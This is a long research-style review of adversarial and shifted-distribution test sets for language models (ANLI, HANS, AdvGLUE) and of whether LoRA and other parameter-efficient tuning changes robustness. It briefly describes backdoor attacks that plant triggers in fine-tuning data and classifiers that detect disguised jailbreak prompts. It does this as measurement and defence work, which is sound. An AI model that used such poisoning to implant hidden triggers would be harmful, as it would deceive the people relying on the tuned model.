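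HANS, the set of word-overlap pairs that BERT failed after tuning on MNLI, needs a similar check because it differs from MNLI. Its sentences are mostly short, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, which is rare in MNLI. These differences could lower overall accuracy. But they also apply to the half of HANS where the overlap rule gives the right answer, and BERT got nearly all of those pairs right, so they cannot explain the failures by themselves. A test set without such a control half leaves more room for other explanations.

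Wrong or disputed labels can also lower a score. Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of automatically generated attacks change the meaning of the text or mislead people as well as models, but their own breakdown gives a lower figure. Between 60% and 80% of the generated examples were discarded because they failed to fool all the source models or changed too much of the text. People then rejected roughly half or more of the remainder, or about 10% to 30% of all the examples generated. An unchecked set would still contain enough of these rejected examples to be unreliable.

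Attacks that people write have the same problem. While collecting ANLI, Nie and colleagues found that the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, and that other people confirmed the label for only about half of those. They kept the unconfirmed examples out of the test set. A linguist later reviewed the 3,200 development examples for *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) and disagreed with the label on only 2% to 3% of them.

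Some labels were correct when written but are now wrong. One ANLI passage describes a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that the film "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the label is "entailment". The label was correct in 2019, but in 2026 the two films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that answers correctly for the current date is marked wrong.

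Even a small share of wrong labels matters if a filter keeps only a model's errors. Suppose 30 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and the filtering model gives the true answer 95% of the time. The model makes about 48 real errors on the 970 correctly labelled items. It also answers about 28 of the mislabelled items correctly, but these are counted as errors, so wrong labels make up about 37% of the filtered set. If the model is correct 99% of the time, there are about 10 real errors and 30 false ones, and the share rises to about 75%.

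Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to MNLI and SNLI and found that the stronger the filtering model, the less the original annotators had agreed on the remaining examples. They could not tell whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult. They point out that disputed examples can be useful if researchers compare a model's predictions with the full distribution of human answers. Ordinary accuracy counts only the majority answer as correct.

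### Items chosen from one model's errors

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They worry that it rewards models for being different without being better. Consider three models tested on 1,000 items:

- Model A gets 900 right. Its 100 errors become the adversarial test set.
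- Model B also gets 900 right, and 40 of its errors are on the same items as A's. It scores 60% on the adversarial set.
- Model C gets 850 right, but only 20 of its errors are on the same items as A's. It scores 80%.

Model A scores zero by construction, although it is as accurate as B, and Model C scores highest despite being the least accurate of the three. These numbers are invented, but ANLI's results show signs of the same problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data, including all of ANLI's training examples.

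| Model | MNLI | ANLI round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the items written to fool BERT, but by less than one point on those written to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which no worker had tried to fool, came first in the later rounds despite a lower MNLI score than RoBERTa, though its lead in round 2 is small enough to be due to chance. The later rounds are harder for every model, which alone could shrink the gap between BERT and RoBERTa but would not explain why XLNet overtook RoBERTa.

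Nie and colleagues take a more favourable view. In rounds 2 and 3, workers faced models picked at random from a group, and models from that group scored well below the 33% that guessing would give. The items therefore exploited weaknesses that several training runs shared, rather than quirks of one set of weights. But the runs also shared an architecture and pretraining, so models with other designs may not have the same weaknesses.

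Phang and colleagues used 18 pretrained models as filters on four datasets, then ranked all 18 on each filtered set. Stronger filters lowered every model's score, except for a few of the weakest models, but the ranking changed from filter to filter. A model usually fell several places on a set filtered with its own pretrained version, and no model rose.

Part of this instability is unavoidable. Most models scored 80% to 90% on MNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. Those lower scores were so close together that a few items could move a model several places in the ranking. Phang and colleagues make this point, but it cannot explain why models did especially badly on sets filtered with their own pretrained versions.

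How well items chosen against one model transfer to other models depends on the kind of item. Besides AddSent, Jia and Liang tested AddAny, which searches for ten words of gibberish that make a model fail. The strings found for BiDAF cut its F1 score to 4.8, but the other three models still scored between 46 and 61 on them. When Jia and Liang instead chose readable AddSent sentences against BiDAF, the other models scored between 33 and 37, close to BiDAF's 34. The readable sentences probably transferred because all four models relied on matching words from the question.

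For attacks that change words or sentence structure, AdvGLUE includes only examples that transferred between models, fooling BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. This seems to have made the set less specific to the source models. RoBERTa averaged 50.2% on AdvGLUE, while ELECTRA, which was not used in the selection, averaged 41.7% despite scoring higher on ordinary GLUE. Selecting against several models does not remove the bias entirely, since the set may still favour a design that shares none of their weaknesses.

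Selection also changes which skills a test set covers. Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering removes examples of anything the chosen model already does well, so a later model could lose such a skill without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues found a shift of this kind in ANLI. Numbers mattered to the answer in 41% of the development items from round 1 and 20% of those from round 3, by which time the model had trained on the earlier examples. Round 3 also drew on news, fiction and other new kinds of text, which may account for some of the change.

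Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary test sets, with wider coverage, more careful labels and enough items to detect small differences. They accept that today's ordinary sets have real weaknesses and that targeted sets help diagnose particular failures. They also see a role for competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid items that fool each system. Each model faces its own attackers, so none gains an advantage because its weaknesses differ from those of a model chosen in advance.

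Nie and colleagues respond to the worry about lost coverage by pointing out that adversarial collection can continue. If researchers keep writing new items against the latest models, the next round can easily target any skill that a new model has lost. This works only while someone funds new rounds. A fixed set, such as the published version of ANLI, keeps any gaps it had when collection ended.

### One broken correlation is one shift among many

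Even a clean adversarial set tests only some of the ways new data can differ from training data. Jia and Liang point out that optimised image perturbations exploit a classifier's sensitivity to changes that should not matter, whereas their attack exploits a reading model's failure to notice important changes, such as "Champ Bowl" in place of "Super Bowl". A model could improve on one weakness without improving on the other.

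Models also rank differently on different parts of AdvGLUE. On items about negation and the order of events, which come from a test suite called CheckList, T5 scored 69.0% and DeBERTa 45.1%. On items about numbers, T5 scored 23.2% and DeBERTa 52.1%. DeBERTa had the highest overall average, but someone choosing a model to process complaints about late deliveries might care more about negation and the order of events. The average depends on how many attacks of each kind the benchmark includes.

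The strongest evidence against reading an adversarial score as a general measure comes from an experiment on training data in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). The experiment randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same passages for the same basic pay, and the first two got a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

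The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the correct ones after training on 11,330 questions. "All attempts" is a random sample of the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. AdversarialQA is a test set that people wrote to fool question-answering models, and the part used here targeted RoBERTa. DROP also came from an adversarial procedure, but the other four test sets did not.

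| Test set | Ordinary questions | All attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA (against RoBERTa) | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |

Training on the successful attempts instead of ordinary questions raised scores on both adversarial sets by more than 9 points and lowered scores on the other four by 6 to 10 points. All six sets are out-of-distribution for this model. An evaluator who looked only at AdversarialQA would therefore have picked the model that did worst on TriviaQA and NewsQA.

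One reason may be that the workers' incentives narrowed the range of questions. In the development data, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues think workers learned to avoid asking about dates because BERT was good at them. Training on all the attempted questions hurt performance less than training only on those that fooled BERT, which suggests that keeping only the successful questions narrows the data further.

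This experiment used one round of data collection, and more rounds might give a different result. Phang and colleagues cite later work by Wallace and colleagues in which models trained on adversarial data from many successive rounds performed better. Mixing in other data also seems to prevent some of the harm. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI's examples to RoBERTa's ordinary training data, the model's MNLI accuracy stayed at about 91%. So adversarial scores and general performance do not have to move in opposite directions, but a rise in one does not imply a rise in the other.

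### Effective robustness

A better model usually scores higher on ordinary and adversarial test sets alike, so a high adversarial score need not mean that anything has made the model more robust. Effective robustness separates the two by asking how much better a model does out of distribution than its in-distribution accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = a_out − β(a_in)

Here a_in and a_out are the model's accuracies in and out of distribution, and β is a curve fitted to the scores of a group of baseline models. Suppose the baseline models always score 32 points lower out of distribution than in distribution. A model that scores 90% in distribution should then score 58% out of distribution. If it scores 60%, its effective robustness is 2 points. A second model that scores 80% in distribution should score 48% out of distribution, and if it scores 55%, its effective robustness is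 7 points.

The first model is still the better choice for someone who wants the most correct answers, since it scores higher on both kinds of data. But a researcher looking for training methods that improve robustness would learn more from the second, because its out-of-distribution score is well above what its general ability would predict.

The same calculation works with Jia and Liang's published scores. A straight line fitted to their 16 models predicts an AddOneSent score of about 0.67 times the ordinary F1 score, minus 4. The BiDAF ensemble had an ordinary score of 80.0, which predicts about 50, but it scored 46.9. The Dynamic Chunk Reader had an ordinary score of 69.3, which predicts about 42, but it scored 45.1. The ensemble did slightly better on the altered paragraphs, but its effective robustness was about −3 points, compared with nearly +3 for the Dynamic Chunk Reader.

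The Mnemonic Reader stands out more clearly, with its single version scoring 56.0, about 7 points above the prediction. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer connecting distant parts of the paragraph helps it weigh all the evidence for the right answer. The prediction line depends on which baseline models are used, and one very weak model strongly affects its slope here, but leaving that model out changes each of these three results by less than a point.

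A similar comparison can change the conclusion about a training method. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), a BERT model trained on small, optimised perturbations of its inputs achieved the best results on AddSent and AddOneSent. The paper attributes this largely to the model's higher accuracy on ordinary questions, because the relative improvement on the altered ones was modest. The training made the model better at the task but not much more resistant to distracting sentences.

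The raw difference between ordinary and adversarial accuracy is a poor substitute for effective robustness. Asael and colleagues built a model that computes how probable the premise is given the hypothesis and each possible label, which stops it from using the hypothesis alone as a cue. The BERT version scored 65.9% on the ordinary SNLI test set and 66.7% on the hard set, while a conventional BERT classifier fell from 90.5% to 80.6%. The lack of a drop is good evidence that the new model did not rely on hypothesis cues, but it was much less accurate than the conventional classifier on both sets.

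Effective robustness has little meaning on a test set built from the errors of the model being tested. BERT scored 86.7% on MNLI and zero on ANLI's first round, because ANLI's makers had removed every item it got right. Any curve fitted to other models would give BERT a very large negative effective robustness, which would reflect that selection.

### Which sets can still separate models

Most of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced. Williams and colleagues mention that GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI in 2020. Of the models that Phang and colleagues tested in 2021 without training them on ANLI, most were at chance on rounds 2 and 3, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. Those rounds therefore distinguished very few models, and these results cannot show whether the rounds distinguish models in 2026.

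Newer models can still fail on HANS. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got most of the non-entailment examples wrong, but this is a single result from a fairly small model and does not show whether HANS distinguishes between the strongest current systems.

The size of a test set limits how small a difference it can detect. Each of ANLI's first two rounds has 1,000 test items, so the standard error of a score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. AdvGLUE has 4,978 test items, but some of its parts are tiny. On the 57 items taken from Adversarial SQuAD, ELECTRA and T5 both scored 52.6% and DeBERTa scored 54.4%, a difference of one item.

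Human disagreement limits what a high score can measure. For AdvGLUE's word and sentence attacks, one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority label on 85% to 92% of items, depending on the task. Bowman and Dahl point out that a model can score higher by predicting which answer most people will give. If two models both score above this range, the difference between them may reflect how well they predict the annotators' habits more than how well they understand the text.

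What a score measures also depends on whether the test items are public. Nie and colleagues released ANLI openly, so a model trained on text from the web may have seen the test items and their answers. Wang and colleagues kept AdvGLUE's test set private and had developers submit their models for scoring. That protects the answers, but developers can still use the public attack methods to make similar examples and train on them. Such training can double a score while leaving the model almost as easy to distract as before, as BiDAF's retraining showed.

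## How parameter-efficient tuning fares on adversarial and shifted test data

Parameter-efficient tuning has shown no consistent advantage over full fine-tuning when test data differ from the training data. The two were about equally robust in the largest comparison, on question answering, and in a small one on HANS. In two studies from 2026, LoRA did somewhat worse than full tuning at recognising disguised harmful prompts, and much worse than a fully frozen image model at recognising generated pictures. Its best results are in detecting user requests that fit none of the known categories.

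### What a small update can preserve and what it can learn

Lester and colleagues found in 2021 that soft prompts did better than full fine-tuning under some domain shifts, where the test texts come from a different field from the training texts. Pretraining data is far more varied than the data for a typical task. They suggested that full fine-tuning may overwrite general features that the task's training set does not need, and that freezing most of the weights might protect them.

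*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) offers indirect support. It compared models' next-token probabilities before and after tuning. The lower LoRA's rank, the closer the tuned model stayed to the original, and full fine-tuning moved it much further than LoRA did at any rank tested. But distance from the original does not show which behaviour changed. A tuned model could match the original on most text and still have learned to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share their words. A model that stays close to the original also keeps any faults the original had.

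The counter-argument is that a shortcut is simple enough for a small update to learn. At rank 1, LoRA's matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an internal vector x, the tuned layer then computes

Wx + (a·x)b

In a rank-one update, a·x measures how strongly the input x contains one feature, and b is the direction in which that feature pushes the output. Suppose earlier layers encode the share of words two sentences have in common as a number s from 0 to 1. Training then only has to set a so that a·x tracks s, and b so that the update raises the score for "entailment". If the frozen model scores "entailment" at 1 and "not entailment" at 2, and the update adds 3s to the score for "entailment", the answer changes to "entailment" for every pair with s above one third. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the update has 8,192 parameters, or one for every 2,048 weights.

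The model keeps all its pretrained weights but now has a shortcut. The example shows that a small update can contain a shortcut, but not that training will produce one. In Utama's experiments, though, RoBERTa still learned to rely on word overlap with half its layers frozen.

### Fifteen shifts in question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models except those that answered without any examples used training data from SQuAD. They were tested on 15 other question sets, whose sources included Amazon reviews, New York Times articles, school textbooks, trivia and medical papers. The parameter-efficient methods were prefix tuning, LoRA and two kinds of adapter.

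The measure was effective robustness, with fully tuned models as the baseline. Models with parameter-efficient tuning did about as well on the other test sets as their SQuAD scores predicted. This was true both for models that marked the answer in the passage and for models that generated it as text.

The prediction line is straight only after the scores are rescaled, which affects how to read small differences. Awadalla and colleagues convert each score p, written as a fraction, to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out scores near the top. Suppose a fully tuned model scores 90% on SQuAD and 65% elsewhere, and the line has a slope of 1 on this scale. A LoRA model that scores 88% on SQuAD should then score about 60% elsewhere. If it does, it drops 28 points, compared with 25 for the fully tuned model, but is no less robust by this measure.

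This result does not contradict Lester's. Awadalla and colleagues did not test soft prompts placed only at the input, and their main results average over all 15 sets. If a method gained 12 points on one set and nothing on the other 14, the average would rise by only 0.8 points. They also chose sets that nobody had made by altering existing questions, so the study says little about adversarial test sets. (DROP, whose makers did collect questions adversarially, is one of the 15.)

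Models given no training examples, or only a few in the prompt (in-context learning), did better than the line predicted. The best in-context learning model scored more than 10 points below the best fully tuned model on SQuAD but roughly matched it on the other sets. In-context learning changes no weights, so this fits the idea that tuning damages general features. But LoRA and adapters change few weights and gained nothing, so the benefit does not seem to grow steadily as fewer weights are trained.

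### HANS and the choice of checkpoint

Mosbach and colleagues compared LoRA with full tuning on HANS, where a model that relies on word overlap fails. They tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on only 16 RTE examples each, then tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, where always giving the same answer scores 50%.

LoRA and full tuning gave very similar results on both RTE and HANS, and both methods improved as the models grew. The results are plotted without exact figures, so a difference of a few points might not be visible. Changing the output layer had a clearer effect. Models that answered "Yes" or "No" through their pretrained output layer did better overall than models with a new, randomly initialised one. Raman's group found the same for attacks on text classifiers.

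The comparison with LoRA depends on how Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A model's accuracy on HANS can change a great deal during a run while its accuracy on RTE changes much less. The researchers tried keeping the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score, the last checkpoint, and the one with the best HANS score. They used the best HANS score when comparing LoRA with full tuning.

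This choice affects their comparison of full tuning with in-context learning. The table gives full tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size. In-context learning has no checkpoints to choose from, so the differences between selection rules come from the tuned models.

| Model size | RTE, best in-distribution | RTE, best on HANS | MNLI, best in-distribution | MNLI, best on HANS |
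|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

For the largest model, the result depends on how the researchers chose checkpoints. Full tuning tied with in-context learning or trailed it slightly when they chose by in-distribution accuracy, but led by 6 to 10 points when they chose by performance on HANS. Training had therefore produced a checkpoint that handled word order better, but a developer with no examples of the shift could not have identified it.

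Such a developer might not need many examples. During training of a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 random out-of-distribution examples correlated with accuracy on the full set at 0.99. Fifty examples are enough to tell a checkpoint that scores 50% from one that scores 80%, but too few to compare two tuning methods that differ by a few points, since the standard error is about 7 points when accuracy is near 50%.

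The best checkpoints from LoRA and full tuning were about equally good. The two methods could still differ when a developer chooses a checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy, because one might reach good checkpoints more often or stay at them for longer. The experiment is also too small to show what happens with thousands of examples that support a shortcut.

Mosbach's group also tested full tuning on Quora question pairs and PAWS, but the results are not useful for comparing methods. On the ordinary Quora data, only 10 of 70 tuned models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer, so most had not learned the task.

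### Safety classifiers on adversarial prompts

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with full tuning on deciding whether a prompt to a chatbot is safe, a task where adversarial inputs are common. It tests an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. Both models have 400 million parameters and the same pretraining data. LoRA at rank 16 trains about 8 million parameters, compared with 396 million for full tuning.

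The training data were 29,095 labelled prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. WildJailbreak, one of the shifted test sets, contains synthetic prompts. About 62% of those in the sample were adversarial rewrites that disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and a smaller set of harmful ones as a check.

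The table's first three result columns give balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing scores 50. The last two columns give the percentage of OR-Bench prompts that each model flagged as unsafe. The tuned models' results are averages over 15 training runs, or nine for the models that also wrote a reason.

| Model and output | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless, flagged | Harmful, flagged |
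|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
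| Untuned 8-billion model, verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Full tuning outperformed LoRA on the encoder and on the decoder that gave only a verdict. The encoder's gap grew from 2 points on familiar prompts to almost 6 on WildJailbreak. On OR-Bench, the fully tuned encoder flagged fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than the LoRA version. The fully tuned decoder also flagged fewer harmless prompts, but it missed more harmful ones, so part of its apparent advantage came from flagging fewer prompts of both kinds. Results for harmless prompts varied widely between runs, with standard deviations as high as 13 to 18 points for some models, which makes these gaps less certain.

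These figures come from learning rates that the researchers fixed in advance, with LoRA's ten times as high as full tuning's. When they later searched for each method's best rate on the encoder, both did best at a quarter of the preset value. At the new rates, LoRA scored 84.4% on Aegis 2.0 and full tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equal under the criterion they had set before the experiment. LoRA's results also varied much less between runs.

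LoRA therefore did worse on familiar prompts mostly because its learning rate was poorly suited to it. The learning rate may also explain the gap on adversarial prompts, but matching in-distribution accuracy would not necessarily close that gap. For example, BERT models with nearly identical MNLI scores have differed widely on HANS.

The text that the decoder learned to produce mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full tuning. Alderete and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model write a one-sentence reason for each training label, then trained the decoder to give its verdict followed by that reason. With LoRA, the decoder's balanced accuracy rose by 4 points on Aegis 2.0 and by 13 on WildJailbreak, and it flagged less than half as many of the harmless prompts as before. The decoder gives its verdict first, so it cannot have used its written reason to reach that verdict, and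 the gain must come from training.

The LoRA decoder achieved its full gain only when the reasons in its training text described the prompt itself. Replacing them with a fixed sentence of similar length gave no gain on Aegis 2.0, so longer training text was not enough. Reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons borrowed without regard to the label kept 42%. Some of the gain may also reflect an unsuitable learning rate for the verdict-only decoder, because halving that rate raised its accuracy by 1.7 points.

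A simple change of format could reverse the ranking of full tuning and LoRA on one model but not another. When Alderete's group put the test prompts in capital letters, full tuning's lead over LoRA on the encoder grew by about 4 points. On the decoder that used a new output layer, full tuning had led by almost 3 points, but LoRA led by almost 3 with the capitalized prompts.

The untuned 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than every tuned model in the table on Aegis 2.0 but higher than all of them on WildJailbreak. It also flagged far fewer harmless prompts. This resembles Awadalla's result for models used without training. However, the model is about 20 times larger and its pretraining data may have included the test sets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving its weights unchanged.

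### Generated images and a fully frozen model

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) found a much larger disadvantage for LoRA in *Simplicity Prevails*, but they compared it with a linear probe, which trains only the final layer, instead of full tuning. They trained detectors to tell AI-generated images from real ones, using three recent image encoders and images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

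The table gives accuracy in per cent. GenImage covers eight generators, including the one used in training. Chameleon contains images collected from the internet, and AIGIHolmes contains images from newer kinds of generator.

| Encoder | Method | GenImage | Chameleon | AIGIHolmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.2 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | LoRA, rank 4 | 73.4 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
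| MetaCLIP 2 | LoRA, rank 8 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Linear probe | 93.8 | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Perception Encoder | LoRA, rank 4 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 87.9 |
| Perception Encoder | LoRA, rank 8 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 89.1 |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 96.4 | 91.4 | 97.2 |
| DINOv3 | LoRA, rank 4 | 95.4 | 80.3 | 97.7 |
| DINOv3 | LoRA, rank 8 | 92.8 | 71.8 | 94.5 |

LoRA did worse than the probe in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues think LoRA fitted details of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and lost more general knowledge of what generated images look like. LoRA can cause forgetting even though the original weights remain. Alderete and colleagues cite work by Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), who found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to the existing ones, and that the new directions cause forgetting.

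However, the comparison doesn't show whether full tuning would have done better. The GenImage score also averages results on the training generator with those on seven others, so it doesn't show how well LoRA learned the original task. A poor learning rate could have lowered both kinds of accuracy, as it did for the safety classifiers.

Freezing an encoder helps only if its features already suit the task. On Chameleon, a test set of real and generated images, a linear probe scored 91.4% with DINOv3 but only 60.8% with the earlier DINOv2. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite photographs instead of web images. A probe on this version correctly classified 94.8% of the real images but only 12.1% of the generated ones. They argue that the web-trained encoders succeed because their pretraining data included many generated images. The test does not prove this,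 because the two versions of DINOv3 were also trained on very different real photographs.

Preserving pretrained features cannot help if they leave out the evidence a task needs, and even the best frozen features missed some changes. In one test, DINOv3 with a linear probe detected only 3% of real photographs that a generator's image compressor had encoded and then rebuilt, while a detector trained for this detected 95%.

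### Spurious tokens and the rank of LoRA

A spurious correlation can involve a single token, such as the director's name in the film reviews that Java and colleagues use as an example. Their method for finding such spurious tokens combines a token's rarity with its pointwise mutual information, which for a token w and a label y is

PMI(w, y) = ln [p(w, y) / (p(w)·p(y))]

PMI is high when a word w and a label y occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose half of 10,000 film reviews are positive. "Nolan" appears in 20 reviews, 18 of them positive, so its PMI with the positive label is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. "Good" appears in 2,000 reviews, 1,500 of them positive, so its PMI is ln(0.75/0.5), about 0.41. The method penalises common words to filter out those like "good", which does describe the film.

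If some layer represents the name "Nolan" as a distinct feature, a rank-1 update could learn a rule based on it, just as it could learn one based on word overlap. It is less clear how rank affects the chance that LoRA learns such a rule in practice. The closest evidence comes from attacks that tamper with training data.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) varied LoRA's rank from 4 to 512 and tested two attacks that tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in some training examples so that the tuned model gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Higher ranks were less resistant to this attack. The other attack aimed to make the model worse in general, and accuracy fell sharply when the rank was below a threshold. Rank made little difference on clean data, so a developer who checked only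 clean accuracy would not have noticed either effect.

A low rank might also offer some protection against ordinary spurious tokens, since a trigger is like a spurious token that the attacker has made unusually reliable. That protection may not extend to natural correlations such as word overlap, which is spread over many examples and many degrees of overlap, and which a model may already represent before tuning. Results on other kinds of data don't give a general rule about rank. On all three of Zhou's test sets, rank 8 did better than rank 4 with MetaCLIP 2 and worse with DINOv3. Ruan's tests with gradient attacks showed no steady trend.

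*FiLoRA* (2026) tested reliance on shortcuts more directly by removing spurious features and checking how often a model's answers stayed the same. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and models guided only by prompts all proved unstable. The study's own method, which controls the internal features LoRA relies on, was more stable. However, its developers ran this evaluation themselves, and stability doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable. The instability of ordinary LoRA is still evidence against the idea that freezing weights prevents reliance on shortcuts.

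A model tuned with LoRA can also come to depend on the exact prompt used in training. *One Token Can Help!* (2024) used LoRA and a single prompt to tune a model to answer questions from retrieved documents. With that prompt, 37.1% of its answers matched the correct one exactly. Accuracy fell considerably with a reworded prompt of similar meaning. With no prompt, the tuned model did worse than the original, even though LoRA had left the original weights frozen. The test does not show whether full tuning would have caused the same dependence.

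Other parameter-efficient designs might generalise better than LoRA. *ShadowPEFT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs a small trainable network alongside the frozen model and uses it to correct the model's internal vectors at each layer. The paper reports better transfer between datasets than with LoRA or its variant DoRA. All three methods keep the pretrained weights frozen, so any such advantage must come from how the trainable part works.

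### Detecting requests outside the known categories

Cho and colleagues report a clearer advantage for parameter-efficient tuning, but only for detecting requests that match none of the known categories. For each request, the model gives every known category a score fᵢ. The best of the measures they tried combines these scores into one number:

p(x) = T·ln Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

T is a constant, and a high p(x) means that the request looks familiar. p(x) does not depend on which category has the highest score. If a model swapped its scores for "lost card" and "stolen card", each request's p(x) would stay the same, but the model would put many requests in the wrong category.

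The table shows AUROC, as a percentage, for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar request gets a higher p(x) than a random unfamiliar one. The Banking77 test uses some kinds of customer request for training and the rest as unfamiliar ones, so the two groups are hard to tell apart. In CLINC, the unfamiliar requests are less similar to the known categories.

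| Method | Trainable share | Banking77 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | final layer only | 89.12 | 91.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 93.73 | 98.41 |
| LoRA | 0.1% | 95.82 | 97.79 |
| LoRA | 1% | 95.29 | 98.50 |
| Adapters | 0.1% | 95.59 | 96.80 |
| Adapters | 1% | 95.37 | 98.50 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.1% | 94.93 | 98.55 |
| Prefix tuning | 1% | 94.39 | 98.62 |

On Banking77, LoRA tuning 0.1% of the parameters ranked 4.2% of pairs wrongly, compared with 6.3% for full tuning. All the parameter-efficient settings beat full tuning on this dataset, including those that tuned 0.5% of the parameters. On CLINC, only four of the nine settings did, by at most 0.21 points.

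LoRA's score on Banking77 varied by 1.2 points between the three shares, with no steady trend, so some of its 2.1-point lead could be chance. The consistent lead of all three methods is stronger evidence of a real advantage, but the lead does not hold for every model. With GPT-Neo, a smaller model, prefix tuning scored between 81% and 90% on Banking77, while full tuning scored 92.5%.

The linear probe scored lowest for GPT-J on both datasets, even though it changed none of the pretrained weights. Zhou found the opposite with images. The recent image encoders apparently already separated generated pictures from real ones, whereas GPT-J needed some tuning to separate the kinds of request well. Preserving pretrained features seems to help more when those features already fit the task well.

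### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Utama's group found that tuning on more data strengthened the overlap shortcut in RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters. Mosbach and colleagues found that extra data improved performance on HANS in their larger models but not in their smallest ones. Awadalla and colleagues found that size had little effect on robustness, but they tuned models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, according to Mosbach's group. Alderete and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between parameter-efficient and full tuning narrows in larger models, so their results at 400 million parameters may overstate the gap for those models.

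More training data can raise a model's accuracy on shifted data while lowering its effective robustness, which is its accuracy on that data relative to what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Awadalla and colleagues' finding that raising the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered the effective robustness of GPT models is therefore compatible with the Mosbach group's finding that more data improved the accuracy of large models on HANS. For example, if tuning raises in-distribution accuracy by 20 points and out-of-distribution accuracy by 5, the model answers more shifted questions correctly, but its effective robustness may fall.

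The choice of baseline can make the same method look robust or fragile. LoRA looks poor in Zhou's study because the linear probe did so well, but good on Banking77 because full tuning did slightly worse. Comparisons with in-context learning have a similar problem, since Mosbach's group point out that earlier studies tested it in very large models against tuning in much smaller ones. In their own tests on RTE and HANS, a tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as in-context learning in a model with 30 billion.

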